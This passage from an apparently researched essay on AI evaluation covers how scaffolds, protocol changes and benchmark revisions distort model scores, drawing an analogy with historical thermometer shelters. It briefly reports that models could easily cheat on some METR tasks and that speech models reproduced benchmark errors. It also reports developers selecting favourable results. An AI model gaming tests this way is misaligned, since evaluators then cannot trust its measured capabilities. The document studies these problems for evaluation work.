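The 95% intervals for Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.5 all include zero, so those differences may be noise. But Haiku's loss is between 17 and 36 points and Gemini's gain between 3.5 and 19, so chance is unlikely to explain why they moved in opposite directions. At Level 1, Haiku again lost 25 points, but the choice between these scaffolds hardly affected the four stronger models. Mainly for that reason, a correction borrowed from any of those four would have predicted the other three to within 2.4 points.

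Results obtained with different scaffolds are hard to convert because the correction for a scaffold depends on the model, which is what the evaluator wants to measure.

Agreeing on a single correction, as ISO did with its coefficient, would not solve this. ISO could choose 6.7 because the two instruments had nearly the same coefficient, but the five corrections on GAIA run from −26 to +11. If evaluators used the average, −3.2, Haiku's converted score would be 23 points too high and Gemini's 14 points too low.

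Part of the trouble comes from using percentage points, since a model that already scores 84% can't gain as much as one that scores 50%. Statisticians often use log-odds instead, which for a success rate p are ln[p/(1 − p)]. Gemini's correction gives Opus a predicted score of 94.6% when applied in percentage points and 91.2% when applied in log-odds, which is closer to the actual 82.4%. But no change of scale can make Gemini's correction work for Haiku, because Haiku's score fell while Gemini's rose.

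### Evidence from coding leaderboards

Five models are a small sample. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, used public results from four coding benchmarks to estimate separate abilities for models and scaffolds. They assumed that the two simply add up:

log-odds of success = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty

This lets them predict how a model will do in a scaffold it hasn't been run in, as long as the data include that model in other scaffolds and that scaffold with other models.

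Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tested that assumption by adding a term for each pair of model and scaffold, using data from 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified and 143 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On both benchmarks, the statistical model fitted significantly worse without the pair term, so the abilities of model and scaffold do not strictly add up. But the pairs accounted for only 4% to 9% of the variance in ability.

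Bulut then held out some of the runs and predicted their scores. When both the model and the scaffold had appeared in other runs, the average error was 4.1 points on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench, it was 7.4 points for new combinations. When only one of the two had appeared, the error rose to about 11 points.

These errors are much smaller than most of those on GAIA, but the scaffold's estimated ability contributed little to the accuracy. Averaging the same model's other runs, without correcting for the scaffold, was almost as accurate, with errors of 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench and 7.2 on SWE-bench.

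A rough prediction is also of little use for comparing the leading systems. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found that the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified were within 8.8 points of each other. Six of the nine interactions they tested on that leaderboard were statistically significant. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, a scaffold from the company EPAM did better than the Agentless scaffold, but with GPT-4o it did worse. They conclude that no fixed scaffold correction can recover a ranking of models from these entries.

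Liu and colleagues' results are more compatible with Bulut's than they seem, because an interaction can be statistically clear and still account for a small share of the variance. Some of the apparent interaction may also come from changes in the scaffolds. EPAM's scaffold appears in all three comparisons that Liu and colleagues describe in detail, and its three entries with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. An evaluator using a correction for EPAM's scaffold would therefore need to know which version it applies to.

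### When only the order matters

An evaluator who can't convert scores may still be able to compare ranks. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, studied results from 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. The aim was to save money by running only some of the tasks, such as those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents (models together with their scaffolds) had solved, and predicting the full result from them.

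Ndzomga measured the accuracy of the predicted scores by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average score. The table shows the R² of the best method for each benchmark, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Agents held out when choosing tasks | Rank correlation | R² for scores |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| All agents in one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
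| A random fifth of all agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

When a whole scaffold was held out, about 90% of pairs of agents were still predicted in the right order, but the predicted scores were much less accurate. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, R² fell below zero while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

Ndzomga explains that ranks stay the same when a change rescales or shifts all the scores together. Suppose three models score 40, 50 and 60, and a new scaffold halves each score and adds 30. The scores become 50, 55 and 60, in the same order. An interaction between model and scaffold can move one model past another.

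The study provides only limited support for comparing models across scaffolds. Scores were hardest to predict when Ndzomga held out agents at random, so new scaffolds can't be the only reason the predictions got worse. More importantly, Ndzomga compared each agent's result on a few tasks with its result on the full benchmark in the same scaffold. This shows that a short test can rank complete systems, but not that models keep the same order in another scaffold.

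*Agent Evaluation Reliability* addresses that second issue by measuring how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree under two scaffolds. Agreement ranges from 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, to 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web. These estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58. Ndzomga's short tests ranked complete systems well on that benchmark.

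On GAIA Level 2, a different model came first with each of Starace's three scaffolds: GPT-5.5 with ReAct, Opus with planner-actor-rater and Gemini with planner-then-executor. If the faulty runs count as wrong, GPT-5.5 also leads with planner-actor-rater. Sonnet came fourth and Haiku fifth with all three scaffolds.

Conversion looks more promising on Terminal-Bench. Bulut estimated the abilities of 25 models without using any runs in Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' results in Terminus 2. Large differences between models often remain when the scaffold changes, but the order of the top few is much less reliable.

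### When a decision needs a level

Ranks are enough for a company that has already decided to buy one of two models, if it tests both in the scaffold it plans to use. They are also enough for a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method beats an old one.

Whether a model crosses a danger threshold depends on its score, not its rank. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. With one scaffold, three models complete 20%, 30% and 40% of the tasks, and with another they complete 45%, 55% and 65%. The models rank in the same order both times, but none would need the safeguards under the first scaffold and two would under the second. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* gives capability thresholds as an example of a use that depends on the scores themselves, and finds scores less reliable than rankings on every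 benchmark it analyses. Ndzomga likewise advises against using the shortened tests for claims about absolute capability.

Absolute performance levels matter outside safety too. A hospital may find that one program codes patient records better than another and still reject both because even the better one makes too many mistakes.

An evaluator can sometimes compare a model with a reference model instead of judging its level directly, as in the EU Code's rule for models that are "similarly safe or safer". But someone must first have judged the reference model's level.

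### Linking scores across benchmarks

Statisticians can also put results from different tests on one scale. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks. The index uses item response theory, a method from education for comparing students who sat different exams. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together, so the index can compare two models that were never tested on the same one.

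According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. A logistic curve then converts the index back into an expected score. In its usual form, with a slope a for each benchmark, the curve is

expected score = 1/(1 + exp[−a·(C − D)])

In an invented example, two benchmarks have difficulties of 0 and 2, and a is 1 for both. A model that scores 73% on the easier benchmark has a capability of 1, so its expected score on the harder one is 27%.

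The parameters describe models and benchmarks, but not the scaffold or token budget. Suppose the model's developer builds an unusually good scaffold for the harder benchmark and reports 50% instead of 27%. That score corresponds to a capability of 2, so the combined estimate will fall between 1 and 2, and some of the scaffold's effect will be counted as the model's capability. If every developer's scaffold helped just as much, the calculation would make the benchmark look easier, and the comparison between models would still be fair.

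The index therefore assumes that elicitation on each benchmark helps all models about equally, or that the differences average out over many benchmarks. They will not average out if one developer elicits its models better on every benchmark.

The index also assumes that one number can summarise a model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reasonably supports this, finding an average rank correlation of 0.73 between 15 benchmarks. But the correlation can't separate ability from elicitation, because scores would also rise together if a developer took more care over every test. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* also reports that a family of models can go from underperforming to overperforming within a single field.

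Adding a scaffold term, as Ge and colleagues do, would address part of the elicitation problem, but only if enough models have run in several scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, 93 of the 111 models in Bulut's data appear in only one scaffold. Bulut recommends that leaderboards run every new model in one reference scaffold, and a few strong models in every new scaffold. Users should still test a model in the scaffold they will deploy, because some interaction between model and scaffold always remains.

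## Changing the protocol without breaking the record

Even a good reference scaffold goes out of date, and so do the tasks that evaluators run in it. When evaluators replace either one, readers can mistake the effect of the change for progress in the models. Meteorologists had the same problem in the nineteenth century, when weather services changed their thermometer shelters.

### From open stands to Stevenson's screen

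A thermometer in the sun reads too high, so early observers shaded theirs in many ways. Some used a north-facing wall. Others used the Glaisher stand, a board with a small roof, which they turned during the day to keep the sun off the thermometers. The stand was open at the front, so air reached the thermometers easily, but so did heat from the ground. In the tropics, observers often used open-sided sheds.

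In the 1860s the Scottish lighthouse engineer Thomas Stevenson designed a box with double-louvred sides to shelter thermometers. Observers at Strathfield Turgiss in Hampshire compared various stands and screens in 1869, and in 1884 Edward Mawley of the Royal Meteorological Society gave Stevenson's design a double roof and a boarded floor. The screen came into wide use only in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, according to Wallis, Osborn and colleagues (2021), which is why long temperature records often combine readings from different shelters.

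Parker (1994), in *Effects of changing exposure of thermometers at land stations*, reviewed how these changes affected the record. Outside the tropics, the earliest readings may typically have been 0.2 °C too warm in summer and by day, and too cold by a similar amount in winter and at night. In the tropics, the sheds probably made early twentieth-century readings about 0.2 °C too warm, and nearby sea-surface temperatures support that estimate. Even so, Parker concludes that little overall bias has built up in land temperatures since the late nineteenth century.

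Opposite errors in summer and winter largely cancel in an annual average, but they distort the trend for each season. Suppose both seasons really warmed by 0.5 °C. If the old summer readings were 0.2 °C too warm and the old winter ones 0.2 °C too cold, the record would show 0.3 °C of warming in summer and 0.7 °C in winter. Wallis and colleagues found a similar pattern in early data, with little summer warming and a marked seasonal contrast, and asked whether it was real or caused by the shelters.

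### Running old and new together

The best way to find the effect of a new shelter is to keep using the old one beside it. At Adelaide, observers took readings in both a Glaisher stand and a Stevenson screen from 1887 to 1947, and Ashcroft, Trewin and colleagues (2022) analysed the daily figures in *The world's longest known parallel temperature dataset*. Both sets of thermometers were exposed to the same weather each day, so a lasting difference between them must come from the shelters, the instruments or their exact positions, not the climate.

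Most stations have no such overlap. *Quantifying exposure biases in early instrumental land surface air temperature observations* (Wallis, Osborn and colleagues, 2024) used parallel measurements to estimate the bias in early records. A correction from another place is less certain than a local one, because a shelter's effect depends on sun and wind.

WMO's guide to instruments advises 24 months of overlap for temperature and humidity when an automatic station replaces a manual one. Older advice was three to five years. An overlap of 24 months covers every season twice, so the second year can be used to check the first. Humidity needs the overlap as well as temperature because the screen affects the wet bulb.

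A shorter overlap can make the record worse. Suppose a station compares its old stand with a new screen only from June to August, finds that the stand reads 0.2 °C warmer, and subtracts 0.2 °C from all its old readings. This corrects the summer figures, but if the stand read 0.2 °C too cold in winter, the adjusted winter figures are 0.4 °C too cold.

After the overlap, the station should publish the difference and keep the original readings. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology does both for its long-term temperature data. Its *Long-term temperature record* describes a catalogue with a detailed history of changes at each site, and adjustments that do not overwrite the original temperatures. Anyone who later finds a better correction can apply it to the original readings.

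### METR's new tasks and software

METR has published the most detailed account of such a change in AI evaluation. It tests AI agents mainly on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and gives each model a *50% time horizon*, which is like AISI's time horizon but for a success rate of 50% instead of 80%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it comes from fitting a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve can be written as

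success rate = 1/(1 + exp[−β·(ln h − ln t)])

where t is the time a human expert needs for a task, β sets the steepness and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%.

In January 2026 METR changed both the tasks and the software that runs them. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. That leaves 102 unchanged tasks, less than half of the new suite. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of these and estimated the rest. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own testing software, with Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute.

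METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some early ones would have needed a very different scaffold, and some were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. The table shows both estimates, in minutes, for the seven models where METR lists them, with confidence intervals in the last two columns.

| Model | Old version | Version 1.1 | Change | Old interval | New interval |
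|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 2.5–10.3 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 4.0–16.1 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 28–94 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 48–165 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 44–144 | 58–170 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 68–281 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 110–1,268 | 170–729 |

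Six of the seven new estimates lie within the old intervals. But the estimates fell for the two models from 2023 and rose for the five from 2025, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the leading horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts a small change in the quantity it estimates in order to have a better suite.

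Averaging the shifts would hide this, because the geometric mean of the seven ratios of new to old horizons is 0.96, which is close to no change. Multiplying the later GPT-4's old horizon by 0.96 gives 8.2 minutes, more than twice its new horizon. The five models from 2025 have an average ratio of about 1.23, which predicts each of their new horizons to within 21%. That error is small compared with the confidence intervals, so a conversion factor might be good enough for the 2025 models, but it fails for the 2023 models.

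The scale itself may explain some of the large shifts for GPT-4. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks using results from 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes. A small change in a model's results can therefore cause a large change in its horizon within that range.

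METR also calculated a longer trend, from 2019, and found a doubling time of 196 days with both versions. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. If the new tasks would have lowered those models' horizons as they lowered GPT-4's, a trend with every model measured on the new tasks would show faster growth. METR labels the trend a hybrid, but it resembles a temperature series that joins readings from a Glaisher stand to readings from a Stevenson screen without a correction.

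### Separating two changes

Because METR changed the tasks and the software together, it needed extra runs to tell their effects apart. It tested three models with every combination of old and new. These are the horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
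| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

These runs are the closest AI equivalent to placing two thermometer shelters side by side. With o3, switching from the old software (Vivaria) to the new (Inspect) lowered the horizon by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. Switching to the new tasks raised the horizon by 23% in Vivaria and by 53% in Inspect. METR concludes that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes, and the results on the new tasks support that.

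Results on the old tasks were more mixed. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, which METR takes as reasonable evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. METR compared the two programs for two more models on the old tasks alone, and the horizon of one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect. METR had also run the older GPT-4 on the new tasks in Vivaria before the model became unavailable, so the change of software cannot have caused its 35% fall.

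### Later revisions

Some revisions need no new runs. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a mistake in its curve fitting. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. An evaluator who has kept the result of every attempt can correct such a mistake for all models, including those that no longer exist.

However, no reanalysis can make up for a shortage of hard tasks. In its February progress report, METR (2026) had already called the new suite nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved almost everything in it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

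METR published its latest revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the revision adds much longer tasks and a few that depend on judgement, and that most of the human times are estimates. Faisal also reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. In January the doubling time was 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024. The tasks, the curve fitting and the starting year all affect the result, so these numbers alone can't show whether progress has sped up.

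The trend is less sensitive to errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would change if the error were larger for harder tasks, for instance because METR had hired stronger people to attempt them. ErnestScribbler could not test this possibility without more data.

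### An index with changing contents

The company Artificial Analysis revises its Intelligence Index, a combined score from several benchmarks, far more often. Version 4.0 averaged ten benchmarks and replaced some that had become too easy, as *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports. In June 2026, the company released version 4.1, with three upgraded tests, one fewer test and new weights (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

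Comparing scores across those two versions can reverse the order of two models. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gave OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol 59, which was 3 points above the July score of 56 for Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting. On 31 May, Opus 4.8 had scored 61 at the same setting, according to lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a copy of the ranking under version 4.0. Comparing Sol's July score with that earlier figure would put Sol 2 points behind.

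In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) made a smaller change by upgrading the AI models that grade some of the answers. Scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same. An evaluator can measure the effect of this kind of change by having the old and new graders score the same stored answers, without running the tested models again.

Version 5 followed in October. The current release, 5.0.1, combines nine evaluations, according to Artificial Analysis. Sebastian Raschka (2026), who keeps a public gallery of AI models, notes that knowledge work, coding, science and general ability now each count for a quarter of the total. Raschka stores scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields and enters "N/A" for any model without a version 5.0 score, even if it has an older one.

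That is the right default. Models with scores in both versions could provide a link of the form

new score = a + b·(old score)

Two models are enough to fix a and b, but checking whether the line holds requires more. Even a line that fits well would mean less than a correction between two thermometer screens, because both screens are meant to measure air temperature, whereas the two versions of the index average different tests. A reader who wants to follow progress across the change would do better to look at individual benchmarks that stayed the same.

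### Why overlap is harder with AI models

Weather stations have to run old and new instruments at the same time, because they can't measure past conditions again. An evaluator can run the old protocol this year and the new one next year, but only with a saved copy of the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but most leading models are available only through a company's service, and the company can withdraw them. Although a climatologist can rebuild a nineteenth-century instrument stand from drawings, nobody outside the company can rebuild a withdrawn model.

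A model that is still available may also have changed. Users of a company's service see a name and a reply, but cannot inspect the model or the machines that run it. The same problem can affect open models run by someone else, and METR looks for a provider with "stable, correct inference" before testing one.

Running the old protocol again can reveal a change in the service. Suppose a model scored 60% under the old protocol in January and 55% under the new one in July. The 5-point drop might come from the protocol, the service, or both. If the model scores 57% under the old protocol in July, then, apart from noise, 3 points come from a change in the service and 2 from the new protocol.

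The hardest problem is how fast models improve. Air temperature stays within the range of a thermometer, but a benchmark can go from too hard to too easy in a year or two. If every current model solves 98% of the old tasks, their scores on those tasks can't predict which will do well on the new ones. An early model that fails all the new tasks doesn't help either. Evaluators then need a chain of overlapping suites, and each link adds error. If each of three links has an independent standard error of 2 points, the standard error of the whole chain is about 3.5 points.

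### Choosing anchor models

Anchor models are the ones that evaluators run under both protocols to link the two sets of results. No standard procedure for choosing them exists, but METR's experience and the noise measurements on coding benchmarks suggest a workable one:

1. Before changing anything, save the old tasks, scaffold and scoring code in a form that still runs, along with every answer the models have given.
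2. Choose about eight models across the whole range of ability that the record covers. Most should solve between 20% and 80% of the tasks in both versions.
3. Take them from at least three developers, because a new scaffold may suit one company's models better than another's. Keep at least two of the eight out of the work of tuning the new protocol, or the anchors may gain more from it than other models do.
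4. Make at least half of them open-weight models, and store copies. For the others, use dated versions and run both protocols within a few days of each other.
5. Run each model several times under each protocol. If the tasks and the software both change, run at least three models in all four combinations, as METR did.
6. Predict each anchor's new score from the shifts of the other seven, and compare the prediction with the actual result.
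7. If the errors stay within a tolerance set beforehand, publish the conversion and the range of scores over which it held. If they don't, end the old series, start a new one and show both for the period of overlap.
8. At each later revision, replace no more than two of the eight anchors, and start with any that have moved outside the useful range.

The number of runs needed in step 5 depends on how much scores vary between identical runs. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, as on SWE-bench Verified, four runs under each protocol measure one model's shift with a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the shifts of two anchors differ by more than 3 points, the anchors probably responded differently to the change.

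Overlap is expensive. Five runs of AISI's hacking tasks cost about $3,500 per model, so eight anchors under two protocols would cost about $56,000. A laboratory that can't afford this could use a random sample of the tasks, or four anchors instead of eight, but it should still include an old, weak model. If METR had re-run only its five models from 2025, it would have seen every horizon rise and missed that GPT-4's fell by half.

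## Where a fixed protocol misleads, and how to notice

Anchor models show how much scores change when a protocol changes, but not whether the protocol was fair to every model. A weather station that always uses the same psychrometer coefficient still overstates humidity in calm air. An AI evaluator who follows a fixed protocol exactly can also get misleading scores, for a wider range of reasons.

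### When identical conditions treat models unequally

A shared scaffold applies the same rules to every model, but models make different mistakes, so a rule that is harmless to one can make another fail. The scaffold OpenHands, for example, stops a run if the model keeps repeating the same failing action. On a payments task in OpenHands, Kimi K3 worked out a design, sent the same malformed edit command four times, and was stopped before it had written any code. The same design passed in two other scaffolds. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 55 ended runs to this rule, 48 of them Kimi's. Another scaffold, PI, sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 runs hung on commands that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most of its commands in PI, and got its best score there on two of three benchmarks.

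Li and colleagues tested five models in four general-purpose scaffolds. They also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. The table shows what percentage of 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks each of these two models solved.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 | Claude by 7.9 |
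| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 | GPT by 12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 | GPT by 17.5 |
| PI | 30.2 | 60.3 | GPT by 30.2 |
| Each developer's own | 49.2 | 55.6 | GPT by 6.3 |

Claude's lead in OpenHands could be chance, because it is only five tasks and only one run per task counted. The 38-point swing between OpenHands and PI is hard to explain by chance. Using each developer's own scaffold would not have settled the comparison, because Claude did better in OpenHands than in Claude Code on this benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score in Codex.

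A similar reversal took place on CORE-Bench Hard, the test of reproducing published research. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran every model in a standard scaffold called CORE-Agent. Then the researcher Nicholas Carlini reported that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. The leaderboard's team confirmed this in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which gives these percentages:

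| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |

Opus 4.1 fell from first place to last. Its score dropped by only four of the benchmark's 45 tasks, which may be noise, but Opus 4.5 gained 16. The better Opus 4.5 result also cost less, $87 instead of $169, according to the leaderboard's pages for *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. That result rose from 78% to 95% after the team corrected grading errors by hand, but the 95% is not comparable with the 42%, which comes from the uncorrected grading.

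The team did not know why Opus 4.5 gained so much. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

Some mismatches are smaller. METR (2026) measured the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of resamples of the results, so the two were about even. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose and rate each step, in only 14.5% of resamples. The jump on CORE-Bench may therefore owe as much to weaknesses in CORE-Agent as to strengths in Claude Code. Yao and colleagues found that choosing a separate scaffold for each model raised the share of new tasks completed in full by about 2.5 percentage points but hardly changed the average score.

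*When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that scaffolds can reverse rankings. But one scaffold, OpenCode, brought three models about equally close to the best result each had achieved in any scaffold. For a comparison, that consistency matters more than a high score. If a scaffold lowers every model's score by the same amount, the differences between the scores don't change, just as the difference between two towns' readings didn't change when both used the same faulty screen.

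### Why tuning each model separately is no simple cure

An evaluator could avoid mismatches by building the best scaffold for each model, but the score would then also measure the evaluator's effort. Suppose models A and B could both reach 70% in ideal scaffolds. An evaluator who has worked with A's family for a year gets 68% from A, but only 60% from B after two days. A appears to lead by 8 points, and nothing in the scores shows that the lead comes from the evaluator's experience.

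The objection is sound, but it also applies in part to shared scaffolds, because their developers tuned them with particular models in mind. METR first developed Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview, although it now regards the scaffold as suited to reasoning models in general. Once developed, a shared scaffold equalises the effort spent on each model, but not how much each model benefits.

A reasonable compromise is to limit the tuning. The evaluator chooses a few scaffolds in advance, spends the same time on each model, and uses practice tasks to pick each model's scaffold before scoring the model on different tasks. METR already does much of this. It uses its development set to choose among scaffolds such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, then runs each model six times on each task in the test set. Publishing the shared-scaffold score next to the tuned one also helps readers notice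 when the shared scaffold misleads. If tuning adds 2 points to one model and 20 to another, the shared scaffold put the second model at a disadvantage.

Adding more tasks will not solve the problem. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* measures how well a leaderboard would preserve the same order under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. For complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, reliability is between 0.94 and 0.99. For the underlying models it is between 0.15 and 0.84. Even with infinitely many tasks, the highest reliability a benchmark can reach for models is

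V(model) / [V(model) + V(pair)/n]

where V(model) is the variance due to lasting differences between models, V(pair) is the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds. If V(pair) is half of V(model), one scaffold limits reliability to 0.67, while three raise the limit to 0.86. On the leaderboards in the study, unlimited tasks would have improved reliability by at most about 0.10. An evaluator with money for more runs may therefore do better to buy a second scaffold than a longer test.

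### How a protocol ages

A scaffold that suits one year's models may not suit the next year's. For instance, a laboratory using a fixed scaffold that doesn't condense earlier material would have scored GPT-5.5 too low on OpenAI's long hacking exercises, even if its scores for older models were about right.

This can distort a trend. Suppose three generations of models can complete 40%, 60% and 80% of a set of tasks, and an old scaffold lowers their scores by 0, 5 and 15 points. The laboratory will record 40%, 55% and 65%. Progress will seem to slow from 15 points to 10, although the models improved by 20 points each time.

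*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's time horizons have this fault. It claims that much of the recent gain in practical ability came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR missed it by using its own, "almost certainly worse" set-up. METR's comparison is evidence against this, at least for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. METR also gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, and the model's time horizon barely changed.

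The critic may still be right about ordinary work. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes, whereas in its tests the model works alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a test by offering further help, even though no user was present. METR's scaffolds do not seem to limit those two models on METR's tasks, but a time horizon does not measure what a person and a coding tool can do together.

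Scoring rules also become outdated. When the CORE-Bench team built its test, the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks, and nobody noticed that the grading was too strict. Stronger agents later found correct solutions that the team had not anticipated, which the automatic grader marked wrong. The team found faults in nine tasks, one of which had become impossible because a web address in the original research no longer worked.

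The same thing probably made progress on SWE-bench Verified look slower than it was. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then audited 27.6% of the benchmark, choosing tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of all tasks, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every task correctly but could not guess what the faulty tests required would therefore have scored about 84%, not much above the best score. On SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, as OpenAI later reported.

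An evaluator can suspect that a protocol is ageing when the leading scores are close together and every model fails the same few tasks. Reading those failures by hand will show whether the models or the grading are at fault. The evaluator can also try a new scaffold on the newest model and an older one. If only the newest improves, the old scaffold no longer suits the newest models, which matter most. The CORE-Bench team sensibly planned ahead for replacing its tasks. It set aside a second collection of research papers, kept the selection private, and decided to use it once an agent passed 80%.

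### Tuning to a known test

Developers can also raise a score by preparing for the test. People often suspect them of this, on evidence that ranges from an admission to the mere fact that they had the opportunity.

The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the published Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Readers would have taken those scores to describe one model. LeCun criticised Meta freely as he was leaving, but his remark is still direct evidence from someone senior. It concerns the choice of which results to publish, not training on the benchmark questions.

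Choosing the best of many attempts has a similar effect. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai law, cites an audit of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models. The audit found that providers had tested dozens of private variants and published the best. If a developer tests 25 equally good variants whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average.

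Speech recognition offers the clearest measurements, because the official transcripts in public tests contain mistakes that a program cannot infer from the recording. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) tested 11 models from a public leaderboard, and most showed signs of benchmark optimisation on at least one check. Some reproduced the official transcript where it was wrong, or where the researchers had masked the relevant sound, yet transcribed the same content correctly outside the benchmark. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) found such behaviour common among the top models on two public benchmarks. These experiments show that the models learned features of the tests, but they do not show that anyone intended this.

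It is also unclear from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified whether developers meant to train their models on the benchmark's material. Every leading model OpenAI tested could repeat the original programmer's fix, or details of the problem, word for word on some tasks. That material must have been in the models' training data, possibly because the benchmark draws on public code that many developers train on.

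A gap between public and private tasks is weaker evidence. *NitiBench+* cites a private imitation of a public arithmetic test, on which several families of models did up to 13% worse than on the original. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of tool use, has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones, and most models scored higher on the public half. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models. If the private half were harder, every developer's models would tend to show a gap, so the differences between developers are more informative than the gaps. *MCP-Atlas* treats those differences as a reason to investigate rather than as proof, because the groups of models are small and uneven.

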